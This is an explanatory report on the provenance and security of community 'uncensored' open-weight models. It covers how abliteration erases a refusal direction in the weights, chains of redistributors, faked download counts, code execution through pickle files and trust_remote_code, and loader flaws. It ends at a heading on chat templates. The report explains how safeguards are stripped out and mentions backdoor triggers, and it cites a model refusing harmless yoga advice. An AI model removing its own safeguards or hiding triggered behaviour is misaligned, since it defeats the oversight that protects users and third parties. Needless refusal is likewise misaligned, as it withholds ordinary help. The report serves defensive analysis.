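# Provenance and trust in community-modified open-weight models with safety removed

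## What is a safety-removed model, and what does a download contain?

A safety-removed model is a language model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The original is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and change its weights. Weights are the numbers that a developer sets by training, and they determine how the model turns text into a reply. Uploaders usually label the altered copies "uncensored" and publish them on model hubs, which are sites that host models for download. The two most important hubs for this report are Hugging Face and the registry of Ollama, a program for running models at home.

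People who use Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama can keep the whole model on a disk, whereas ChatGPT users send text to a company's computers and never hold the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report* that releasing a model this way is irreversible, because the developer cannot recall copies or make anyone install a fix. They also distinguish open-weight from open-source models, because most developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Even an official release therefore comes with an incomplete record of how the developer made it.

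People give ordinary reasons for wanting a model that does not refuse. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford objected that the usual models reflect American culture, refuse to help with fiction that has evil characters, and overrule the owner of the computer they run on. In NPR's May 2026 piece *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the head of an AI security company cites cybersecurity research as a use, and a counterterrorism researcher suggests police could use altered models to simulate attacks.

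The main worry is that people can use the same file to get help with a crime, and that nobody can see them do it because the model runs offline. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a supply-chain survey by 10a Labs, covers 1,643 applications built around such models on the code-sharing site GitHub and classifies 25% of them as explicitly malicious. That figure is rough because a language model classified the applications and nobody checked the results against human classifications.

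Those are dangers to other people, but the person who downloads the file also takes a risk by trusting the account that altered it and every account that handled it afterwards.

### How refusals come out of a model

Developers first train a model to continue text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of examples, to follow instructions and refuse requests they consider harmful. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters around it. On a private computer, the user decides whether any filter runs, so the refusals that remain are the ones in the model's weights. 10a Labs defines "uncensoring" as removing those refusals.

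Producers, the accounts that remove refusals and publish the result, use three methods. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that contain no refusals. Abliteration edits the weights directly, with no further training, to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal. Merging blends the weights of an already altered model with those of another, often to gain a skill such as reasoning. Producers can use more than one method on the same model. For example, the Dolphin model that the company Venice.ai commissioned involved both fine-tuning and a direct edit.

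The practice took off in 2023 with Hartford's "uncensored" versions of WizardLM and Vicuna, two open chat models. Their makers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals. Hartford removed the refusals from the training examples and trained again on the rest. The filter also removed answers Hartford considered biased, so the resulting models reflected one person's judgement of bias. A commenter under the post wondered how anybody could make that judgement automatically. TheBloke, an early redistributor (an account that converts and republishes models someone else altered), then released a compressed version of the largest of these models for home computers, as *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*.

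Abliteration is based on a finding about directions, the term researchers use for consistent patterns in the long lists of numbers that hold a model's intermediate results. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that controlled refusal. Erasing that direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The paper also showed that a simple edit to the weights makes the erasure permanent.

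How well the edit works can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Arditi and colleagues tried their edited models on 159 harmful requests from a standard test. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with about 80% of them without its default system prompt, but only about 23% with it. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference (75% without, 79% with). Two people running identical altered weights can therefore get quite different behaviour if their system prompts differ.

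Later research also suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions for them. Some refusal components remain after researchers erase one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarizes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which a model could still internally represent a request as harmful after it had stopped refusing. The word "abliterated" on a download is therefore best read as the name of a procedure, not a guarantee that every refusal has gone.

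### The parts of a download

On a hub, a model is a folder of files. A typical one holds these parts:

- The weights, by far the largest part. Most uploaders now store them as safetensors, a format designed to hold only numbers and their description. Older models often use pickle, a Python format that Hugging Face's *Loading models* calls insecure, because a pickle file can run code when a program loads it.
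- The configuration, a short text file that gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar facts. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* calls it the model's blueprint. The loading program needs it to put the weights in the right places.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments (tokens) that the model works with and turns the model's output back into text.
- The chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into one continuous text. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat model only ever continues a sequence of tokens, so something has to mark where the user's words end and where the reply should begin.
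- Python code, in some repositories only, for model designs that the standard software does not know. jifengwu2k (2026), in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, describes the option that downloads this code and executes it. The user has to switch it on, and its name, "trust_remote_code", is a fair description of what the user is doing.
- The model card, the page of description that a visitor to the hub reads first.

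The uploader writes the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* says the card should describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training data and test results. The uploader can also name the model that the new one derives from, and the hub displays that entry and lets visitors search by it. The hub infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy, but the uploader can set that label by hand. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says that publishers may omit the card entirely. The lineage shown on the hub is therefore based on what uploaders report.

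Most home users get the same parts in a single file, in a format called GGUF. Hugging Face's *GGUF and interaction with Transformers* lists the configuration, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the weights among the file's contents, and the chat template is usually included too. GGUF files are also usually quantized, meaning they store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Inspecting the template before running the model is harder in this format, because the template is stored inside a file of many gigabytes instead of as a separate, readable file on the hub. The user needs a tool, or the hub's own viewer, to see it.

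### From Alibaba to a laptop

A model can pass through several accounts between its developer and a user. Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, is an example. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released it on 24 February 2026. According to Qwen's card, the official repository holds the weights and configuration files of the finished, post-trained model. Alibaba alone decided what is in these files, so a user who downloads them from there is trusting one large company with a reputation to protect. The user also needs a powerful computer, because 27 billion weights at the usual 16 bits each take up about 54 gigabytes.

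An altered copy appeared three days later. Featherless, a service that runs models for customers, lists it in *Huihui-Qwen3.5-27B-abliterated* (2026), with 27 February as the publication date and huihui-ai as the producer. In its card for a smaller model, *Huihui-Qwopus3.5-9B-v3-abliterated*, huihui-ai describes the method as "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation". At this step one account held every file and could have changed any of the weights, template, configuration and card. It had to change the weights to remove refusals, and the edit that Arditi and colleagues published changes weights throughout the network. A user who compares the copy with Alibaba's original will therefore find differences throughout, and cannot tell from those alone whether the removal of refusals is the only change.

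A different account, gsting, hosts a repository called *Qwen3.5-27B-abliterated*, whose card has huihui-ai's heading and description. The repository may well be a faithful mirror of huihui-ai's, but the card is not evidence of that, because anyone could copy it and attach it to different weights.

The redistributor mradermacher converted huihui-ai's model to GGUF in sizes from 10.2 gigabytes (the most heavily compressed) to 28.7 gigabytes, and recommends two versions of about 16 gigabytes as fast. Quantization rewrites practically every weight, so mradermacher also had the chance to change anything, and a comparison with huihui-ai's files would again show differences throughout. The conversion also determines which chat template goes into the package. Someone has since copied mradermacher's model card to a second hosting site, which adds one more account to the chain for anyone who downloads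 there.

In the last step, a program runs the model on the user's laptop. LM Studio is one such program, and its catalogue entry *Qwen3.5 27B* lists a minimum of 17 gigabytes of memory for the official model, which a well-equipped laptop has. The program has its own settings, and the user can add a system prompt. A system prompt can change an altered model's behaviour a great deal, as the Llama-2 figures show.

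On Ollama, huihui_ai publishes *qwen3.5-abliterated*, a 17-gigabyte version that a user can start with one command. The page lists 135,700 downloads. The account name differs slightly from huihui-ai on Hugging Face, but that account's model card directs readers to the Ollama page. The Ollama file has nearly the same size and name as one of mradermacher's, but a different account uploaded it, and these similarities don't show that the two files contain the same weights.

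The Ollama page also groups models with different origins under the heading "qwen3.5-abliterated". One of its 58 versions is a model that huihui-ai made from Qwopus3.5-9B-v3, which came from another community account, Jackrong. Anyone who picks that version is also relying on Jackrong, whose name appears on the Hugging Face card but not in the heading.

### Four questions inside the word "trust"

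Deciding whether to trust such a download involves at least four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Whether a file is safe to open depends mainly on whether loading it can run someone else's code on the user's computer. That depends on the storage format, the loading program and its bugs, and whether the user has enabled the repository's Python code. This risk is separate from the risk that the model gives harmful answers, and a download can have either one without the other.

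Some of an uploader's claims about a model's behaviour are easy to test. For example, a user will soon notice if an "uncensored" model still refuses requests. Behaviour that the description leaves out is harder to detect. A chat template can insert instructions into the conversation unnoticed, and weights can contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. Weeks of satisfactory use are weak evidence against a backdoor, because whoever planted it would have wanted the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

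Whether a download is the model named on its label is a question of provenance, the record of who made a file, from what, and with which changes. The gsting repository shows why this question needs separate treatment. Even if its files open safely and the model answers every request, the files could derive from an earlier version, a different producer's edit or another model entirely. That matters to someone who wants to report a fault, repeat an experiment or comply with a licence.

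The fourth question is whether the altered copy is as good as the original, and it arises even when everyone in the chain has been honest. Removing refusals changes the weights and quantization changes them again. Either can reduce the model's accuracy or its calibration, the match between how confident it sounds and how often it is right. Arditi and colleagues reported that their edit had minimal effect on other capabilities, but they chose the direction for each model partly by checking that the model otherwise changed little. A volunteer who releases an altered copy three days after the official release may not have taken the same care.

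## Who makes and repackages these models?

One account altered Qwen3.5-27B and a second converted it for home computers, which is a common route. 10a Labs published the most detailed survey of the accounts involved in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They collected 17,727 candidate repositories (folders that each hold one upload) and used the language model GPT-5 to sort them, rejecting about 30% as false hits. The rest date from January 2024 to early March 2026 and include 3,471 original safety-removed models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models in formats such as GGUF. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so these totals are estimates.

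### Two groups of accounts

At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals and at least 1,011 redistributed them. Only 24% of producers also redistributed models. Most producers (61%) published a single model, but 22 accounts made 31% of all originals.

A few accounts do most of the redistribution. Mradermacher alone made 2,905 of the 8,164 redistributions (36%). Triangle104 made 936 and RichardErkhov made 364, so the three accounts together made 52%. RichardErkhov identifies as part of "Team mradermacher", so the three may not be independent.

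The average original has 2.4 redistributions, but a popular producer's models have many more. Other accounts repackaged huihui-ai's 192 originals about 1,800 times, or roughly nine times each.

The person who uploads a file is usually not the person who altered the model. A redistributor can vouch for its own conversion, but it normally knows only what the producer published about the alteration. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. Redistributors take files from producers' public pages, and some convert whatever users ask for. Mradermacher, for example, runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions and partly automates its conversions. A request for a smaller copy is not evidence that anybody has examined the model, so a familiar redistributor's name can make an unknown producer's work look better vetted than it is.

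Some people depend on a redistributor that an application's developer chose for them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a paid role-play service that ran two Dolphin models from copies made by the redistributor QuantFactory. The service renamed the models, which hid their origin from subscribers.

### More producers, working faster

Removing refusals used to take some knowledge of a model's internals. In November 2025 producers began to use software that automates the job. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

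Automation may not explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026, and the remainder, about 150 a month, is still well above the old monthly total. Some of that remainder may also be automated, since 21% of all originals have no information on how the producer made them.

Hugging Face's listings show similar growth. NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models there in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, using a slightly wider set of tags.

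A working safety-removed model used to be weak evidence that its producer understood the procedure, and now it is hardly evidence at all. One producer, MuXodious, used the automated method on 72 families of base models in 79 days, a pace that leaves little time to test each result.

### Copies outlive the original

Deleting a producer's repository does not delete the copies under other accounts, in other formats and on other hubs. Similarly, the redistributor Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected the data for its survey, but according to the survey, copies of Triangle104's 936 redistributions persist elsewhere. The survey does not give the number of remaining copies.

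Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting sites for the safety-removed models they had found on Hugging Face, and located copies of 3,826 of them, or 33%. Nearly all were on OpenCSG and ModelScope, where the descriptions listed Hugging Face as the source. Some users also pass copies to each other by file sharing, outside any hub.

If a producer withdraws a model after finding a fault, copies can remain online, and even a careful downloader who gets the GGUF version from another account may never learn of the fault. The original page also disappears, along with the producer's description, users' complaints and the files needed to check the copy against the original. The same problems arise when a hub removes a malicious upload but copies of it remain.

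### Why three studies give three totals

Two earlier studies counted the same kind of model and got different numbers. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions on Hugging Face for 18 keywords and kept the models that generate text.

Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 candidate models and recorded which model each one derived from and which datasets its maker had used. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, then trained a neural network to label the rest using these links. This method can catch a model whose page never mentions refusals but lists a training set full of harmful answers. But most of the candidates came from keyword searches, so a model with an innocuous name and no listed relatives could escape this method too.

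| Study | Period covered | Repositories found | Compressed copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | to 1 July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| Sokhansanj | to 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | at least 4,609 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360, including 178 datasets | 8,164 |

Part of the difference comes from the dates each study covers. The 10a Labs survey leaves out everything from 2023, including Hartford's first models and TheBloke's versions of them. But it covers the months after automation, which the other two studies miss.

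Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which can match models that have had no refusals removed. Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, which includes models that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J. Few people would call those models community-modified, and including them distorts the study's download figures. Seven original releases from the company Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI make up about 40% of all the downloads it counted.

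The totals are confusing mainly because all three studies count repositories, and most of those hold a compressed copy of another model. Without the compressed copies, the totals are much closer: about 2,950 for Lin and colleagues, at most 4,000 for Sokhansanj, and about 4,000 originals and merges for 10a Labs. Some of this agreement is luck, since the studies cover different periods and use different definitions, but all three found roughly a few thousand altered models, repackaged several thousand times. Even the smaller totals may count the same weights more than once. A repository like gsting's, which carries another producer's description, may hold the same weights as the one it resembles and still count as a second original.

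Two of the studies also tested whether the models behave as labelled. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. The altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 judged the answers. Sokhansanj also judged 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. Ten of the 20 altered models came from mradermacher, Triangle104 and tensorblock, all of which 10a Labs lists among the top redistributors. The test therefore gives some evidence about the repackaged files that home users run, as well as about producers' originals.

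The 80% comes from a selection that favoured large and recent models, so it is not an average for all 8,608 repositories. Lin and colleagues got a lower figure for 84 uncensored models, which answered 69% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 censored models. This evidence suggests that models labelled "uncensored" usually do refuse fewer harmful requests, but the typical one still refuses between a fifth and a third of them.

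### Who the uploaders are

Most uploaders are pseudonymous. Sokhansanj judged from account names that individuals and small teams run nearly all of the 1,303 accounts in that study. A British company registration suggests a name for TheBloke, but Sokhansanj calls the identification putative. Sokhansanj took mradermacher, the largest account, for a single contributor, but 10a Labs reports that the account describes itself as a team. 10a Labs did not try to identify who was behind any account.

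A few participants are easier to identify. Hartford publishes under his own name, and Venice.ai, which commissioned a Dolphin model from him, is a company with paying customers. But after the model's release, community accounts republished it 73 times through the same channels as everyone else's. A customer who downloads one of those copies has no more assurance from Venice.ai than from any other company whose model a stranger has converted.

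That leaves the reputation of the account. Sokhansanj found that the top 20 accounts received 85.8% of all recorded downloads, and the top five 60.6%, and inferred that users are drawn to providers with established reputations. That may be true of some users, but the top 20 also hosted 54% of the repositories, so part of their lead comes from publishing more. Mradermacher received 21.5% of the downloads, only slightly more than its 18.5% share of the repositories.

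An account's reputation is mostly evidence of what users can see. An account that has published thousands of working conversions over two years has shown that its files load and that the models in them produce sensible text. It also has a reputation to lose. Many of its users would complain about a broken file, but few could spot hidden behaviour.

### What a download count measures

Many visitors to a hub look first at a model's download count, which measures requests to a server. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub adds one download whenever a program requests a particular file from the repository, by default the configuration file, even if the program only asks for information about the file without fetching it. In GGUF repositories every model file counts, so one person who copies a folder with twelve sizes of the same model adds twelve downloads.

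Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures are "not deduplicated by user", so the same person can be counted more than once. Organisations can buy access logs for their own models and work out the number of unique downloaders, but ordinary visitors cannot.

Download counts can also understate use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, notes that a company can download a model once and run it for any number of customers. Automated testing and bots inflate the counts, especially for small models, which are the ones most producers alter. The report nevertheless found that downloads correlate strongly with all the other usage data available to it. Download counts are a reasonable guide to whether people use Qwen more than Llama, but it is much harder to tell from them whether 5,000 people have used a particular repository.

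Researchers clean download counts before using them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For its measure of current popularity, it also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because so much of that traffic is automated. The download count on a model's page has none of these adjustments.

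Compressed copies probably attract well over 10% of downloads of safety-removed models, although Sokhansanj reports a share of only about 10%. The reported share would make redistributors far less important than their number of uploads suggests. But the same paper attributes 9.2 million downloads to mradermacher, which specialises in compressed copies, and only 2.76 million to all the GGUF repositories it could classify. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels, treated repositories without a label as uncompressed and set aside a third of the models as unclear.

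Download counts are also easy to fake. In May 2026 a malicious repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The AI security company HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Some of the same accounts followed another uploader, whose malicious repositories included one labelled as an uncensored GGUF model. The first repository's download count was nearly twice that on huihui_ai's Ollama page for its altered Qwen3.5, which by all appearances is genuinely popular, so someone choosing between the two by downloads alone would have picked the malware.

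Likes and polished descriptions are not much better. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models on Hugging Face have in common, found that the length of the documentation predicted popularity better than any other feature. The malicious repository had copied its description almost word for word from OpenAI. The study also found that compressed models were more common among those with few likes, possibly because people download them as a convenient form of a model they already know. Having few likes is therefore weak evidence against a redistributor.

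Even an accurate count of real users would not show how many of them had inspected the model. Ten thousand users may each have seen the same number and assumed that somebody else had checked.

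## Can loading a model file run code on the user's computer?

Loading a model file can run code on the user's computer through the file format, Python code in the repository or bugs in the loading program. This code usually has the same access to the computer as the user, so it can read saved passwords, copy documents or install other software.

### How a model becomes a file

A running model exists in memory as connected objects, such as tables of weights and the layers that use them. Serialization converts these objects into a sequence of bytes for storage on disk, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from the bytes. According to *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), the saved file can include the model's design and training state as well as its weights.

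Model files come in two main kinds. Some describe the data, for example by stating that a table has 4,096 rows and then listing the numbers, and leave the loading program to build the objects. Others give instructions for rebuilding the objects. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) calls these data-based and code-based formats. Safetensors and GGUF are data-based, and pickle is code-based.

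### Why pickle files can run code

Pickle spread because it can save almost any Python object with little work from the programmer. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a list of instructions that a small machine inside Python carries out in order. Most are routine, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But some import a function by name from the software on the user's computer, and others call that function with values that the file supplies.

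Pickle allows function calls because some objects cannot be rebuilt from values alone. For example, a table of weights may need a function that reads its numbers from elsewhere and arranges them in memory. The programmer can specify this function, and pickle records its name in the file.

Ordinary pickle loading does not check whether the function named in the file has anything to do with models, so whoever writes the file can name one that starts another program. The function runs during loading, before the user has typed anything, and the model may work normally afterwards. Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

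A file's name doesn't always show whether it contains pickle. PyTorch, the most common software for building models, can read pickle instructions from inside an archive. Other files have an extension associated with pickle but don't need pickle.

### What safetensors and GGUF leave out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. GGUF followed in August 2023, mainly to make models fast to load and use. Neither format includes an instruction to import and call a Python function.

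| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the file may contain | Almost any Python object, with instructions to import and call functions | Weights and their description | Weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template |
| What the loader does | Carries out the instructions in order | Reads the weights that the file describes | Reads the parts that the start of the file points to |
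| What the loader rejects | No function by default in plain Python; functions outside an approved list in PyTorch's restricted mode | Files whose declared contents do not fill them exactly | Does not reject extra bytes at the end, which it ignores |

Someone can hide an entire program after the last weight in a GGUF file, and the model will load and behave as before, with no warning. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the file's layout: a header, a table of settings, a list of the weight tables, some padding and then the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read the ranges that the header specifies, so they ignore anything after the last weight. The safetensors loader would reject a file with the same addition.

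The extra bytes do nothing by themselves, because the loader never reads them. Something else, such as a command the user copies from the model's reply, has to extract the program and start it. A GGUF file can therefore be safe to load and still contain malware.

The chat template in a GGUF file is also a program. Düzgün notes that C++ runtimes process it in a restricted engine without Python, so the usual template attacks on the operating system fail there. The template can still change the model's input.

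The safety of a data-based format also depends on the program that reads it. Digregorio and colleagues examined loading modes that their makers promote as secure and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model file run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library whose files describe a model's design in JSON, a text format for data. The researchers conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. Their survey of practitioners also found that labels such as "safe mode" made people trust these settings.

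That conclusion is right as a general rule, but the six flaws are weaker evidence about safetensors. The modes in the study try to restore a complete model, which can include custom parts, so the loader has to make many decisions. A safetensors file holds only weights, so its loader does far less, and independent auditors have reviewed the format. GGUF loaders do more than safetensors loaders because they also handle settings, a tokenizer and a template.

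### How common pickle still is

Two studies of popular Hugging Face repositories differ widely on how many contain pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3%, or 929 of 10,023 repositories. *DITTO* also reports 9,544 pickle-based models, but this is a count of files, an average of about ten in each of the 929 repositories, and is easy to misread as 95% of all the repositories studied.

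The results probably differ mainly because of the repositories' ages. Qin and colleagues included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age. New uploads seem to have moved away from pickle, while many older models remain popular. The methods also differ, since Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions and Qin and colleagues checked some of the doubtful files, but those checks ruled out only 580 of 10,125 suspected files, far too few to explain the gap.

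Kellas and colleagues also found that repositories containing pickle files had over 2.1 billion monthly downloads, and that the number was still rising. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count does not show which file people loaded. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million.

A pickle file is not a sign of malice. Qin and colleagues list OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM among the publishers of recent pickle files, and the most popular such file had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

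Neither study reports separate figures for safety-removed models. Pickle is probably less common among the copies home users run, because most of those are GGUF files. Someone who downloads an older model or a producer's original has more reason to check for pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose uploaders had added a pickle file, even though the official releases used safetensors. The added file recorded the fine-tuning settings, which aren't needed to run the model, so a user can leave it unopened.

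### Limiting what a pickle file may do

A loader can make pickle safer by blocking calls to most functions. PyTorch's restricted mode, the default since version 2.6, allows only a short list of functions that ordinary model weights need and stops loading if a file uses any other. Some harmless models need functions outside the list, however. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one file that this mode could not load. Some libraries switch the mode off so that their own models will work, which leaves their users without the protection.

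PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single list with one for each type of model. It works in two stages:

1. Before anyone opens the untrusted file, PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that normally loads such models. It works out which classes (types of object) a genuine model could contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them. The result is one list of things that the file may import and a shorter list of things that it may call.
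2. During loading, PickleBall takes the place of Python's pickle loader and enforces both lists. If a file tries to import something else, PickleBall inserts a harmless placeholder. Loading can continue, but any attempt to use the placeholder causes an error.

The placeholders help because genuine files often contain leftovers from training that nobody uses again. A loader that stopped at every unexpected name would needlessly reject those files.

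The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 that they classed as malicious. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 malicious ones. PyTorch's restricted mode also blocked all 84, but loaded only 157 of the harmless models (62.3%). PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, which it has to do again only when the library changes. It increased loading time by less than 3% on average.

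Most of PickleBall's failures came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. PickleBall loaded 19 of the 63 YOLO models and 182 (96%) of the other 189. PyTorch's mode loaded every test model from 12 of the 16 libraries, and those 12 include most of the text libraries. Someone who runs only language models would therefore probably gain little from PickleBall over an up-to-date copy of PyTorch.

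The perfect blocking rate applies only to known attacks. Of the 84 malicious samples, two existing scanners had already found 82 on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was harmless. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do damage, although they knew of no such attack. The lists cover only what happens in the pickle file, so they don't protect against altered weights or against Python code elsewhere in the repository.

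### Python code that comes with the model

Repositories with unusual model designs have a good reason to ship Python code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that represents word order in a new way. If its developers didn't supply the code that applies the weights, every user would have to write it.

Switching on "trust_remote_code" in Hugging Face's transformers library, the standard Python software for running language models, lets the repository's Python files do anything that other programs on the user's account can do. This code is separate from the weights, so storing the weights as safetensors does not protect against it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in one attack from November 2026, the code ran before the library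 had read any weights.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). The share was higher on OpenCSG (3.20%) and ModelScope (4.65%), which also host copies of safety-removed models. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the repositories with custom code were for text generation, so language model users are fairly likely to come across it. The researchers identified these repositories by tags and file names, and some may load without the code.

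The researchers also ran programs that look for risky coding patterns. One, Semgrep, flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for unsafe deserialization, including the use of pickle. Such a pattern is not evidence of an attack, but it means that a repository with safetensors weights can still expose users to the risks of pickle through its Python code.

One threat in the study is a "malicious fork", in which an attacker copies a harmless model, changes its code and presents the result as an improved version. Safety-removed models are also altered copies uploaded from other accounts, so a malicious fork would not look unusual among them. Another threat in the study is an attacker taking over a trusted account. The uploader's long record of good files would then make the attack more effective.

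Abliteration changes a model's weights but not its design, so the altered copy should not need any Python code that the official release does not. If the official release has custom code, as DeepSeek-R1 does, a user can compare the two versions of that code line by line. This is much more informative than comparing the weights, which differ throughout even in a copy with no malicious changes.

### Bugs in the loading software

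Leaving "trust_remote_code" off is supposed to stop a repository's code from running. In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in two Hugging Face libraries that let the code run anyway.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the flaw most relevant to language models. A malicious entry in a model's configuration file could make the transformers library download and run code from another repository without warning the user. Pluto Security says the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers with the optional kernels package installed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. In either case, the advice is to install 5.3.0 or later.

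SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) cites an estimate of 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions. The number of exposed computers was certainly far lower, because downloads include repeat installations and Pluto Security counted only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package in the same six months. It argues that the package is common on the powerful systems attackers most want to reach, which may be true, but those are not typical home computers. Slow updating prolonged the problem. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

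The other library, diffusers, runs models that generate images, video and audio. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes three publicly catalogued security flaws in it with the same cause. Diffusers checked for custom code at one stage and loaded the code at a later one, so it could run code it had never checked. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the flaws severity scores of 8.8, 7.5 and 8.8 out of 10. Hugging Face fixed them by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code.

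Downloading a model first and loading it from disk did not always help. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) describes cases where diffusers skipped the check entirely for a model already on the user's computer. GCVE (2026) lists a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works) for the flaw with the lowest score, but no known attacks. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* covers the remaining entry.

| Library | Flaw | Affected versions | Fix |
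|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | CVE-2026-4372 | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the kernels package | 5.3.0, released 4 March 2026 |
| Diffusers | CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0, released 30 April 2026 |
| Transformers | CVE-2026-80047 | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | None available on 1 September 2026 |

The last flaw in the table is less serious. One function in transformers saves a repository's Python file before asking the user for permission, according to *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. The library still waits for permission before running the file, but the file stays on the disk even if the user says no, and a later load might use it. CERT/CC recommends clearing the folder where the library keeps downloaded code and not using this function with untrusted repositories.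 Installing version 5.3.0 to fix the earlier flaw would not have fixed this one.

Zaban and Shani also found that, in some cases, a repository's owner could change the code after a user had approved it, and transformers would run the new version with only a warning. Users can reduce this risk by telling the library to use a specific revision of the repository, ideally one whose code they have read.

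These flaws don't affect someone who only runs GGUF files in a program such as llama.cpp, which has its own loader. That loader could also have serious bugs, so the user has the same reason to keep it up to date.

The redistributor who made the GGUF file may have been more exposed, because conversion usually uses Python software to read the producer's original files. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that lets a malicious model file run code when someone converts it. The flaw is in the converter for one model design, SEW, not in the conversion of language models to GGUF. But a similar flaw in a tool that redistributors use could be serious, since some of them convert strangers' models automatically and in large numbers. An attacker who gained control of a redistributor's computer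 might publish altered files under a name that thousands of users trust.

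## Can a chat template give a model hidden instructions?

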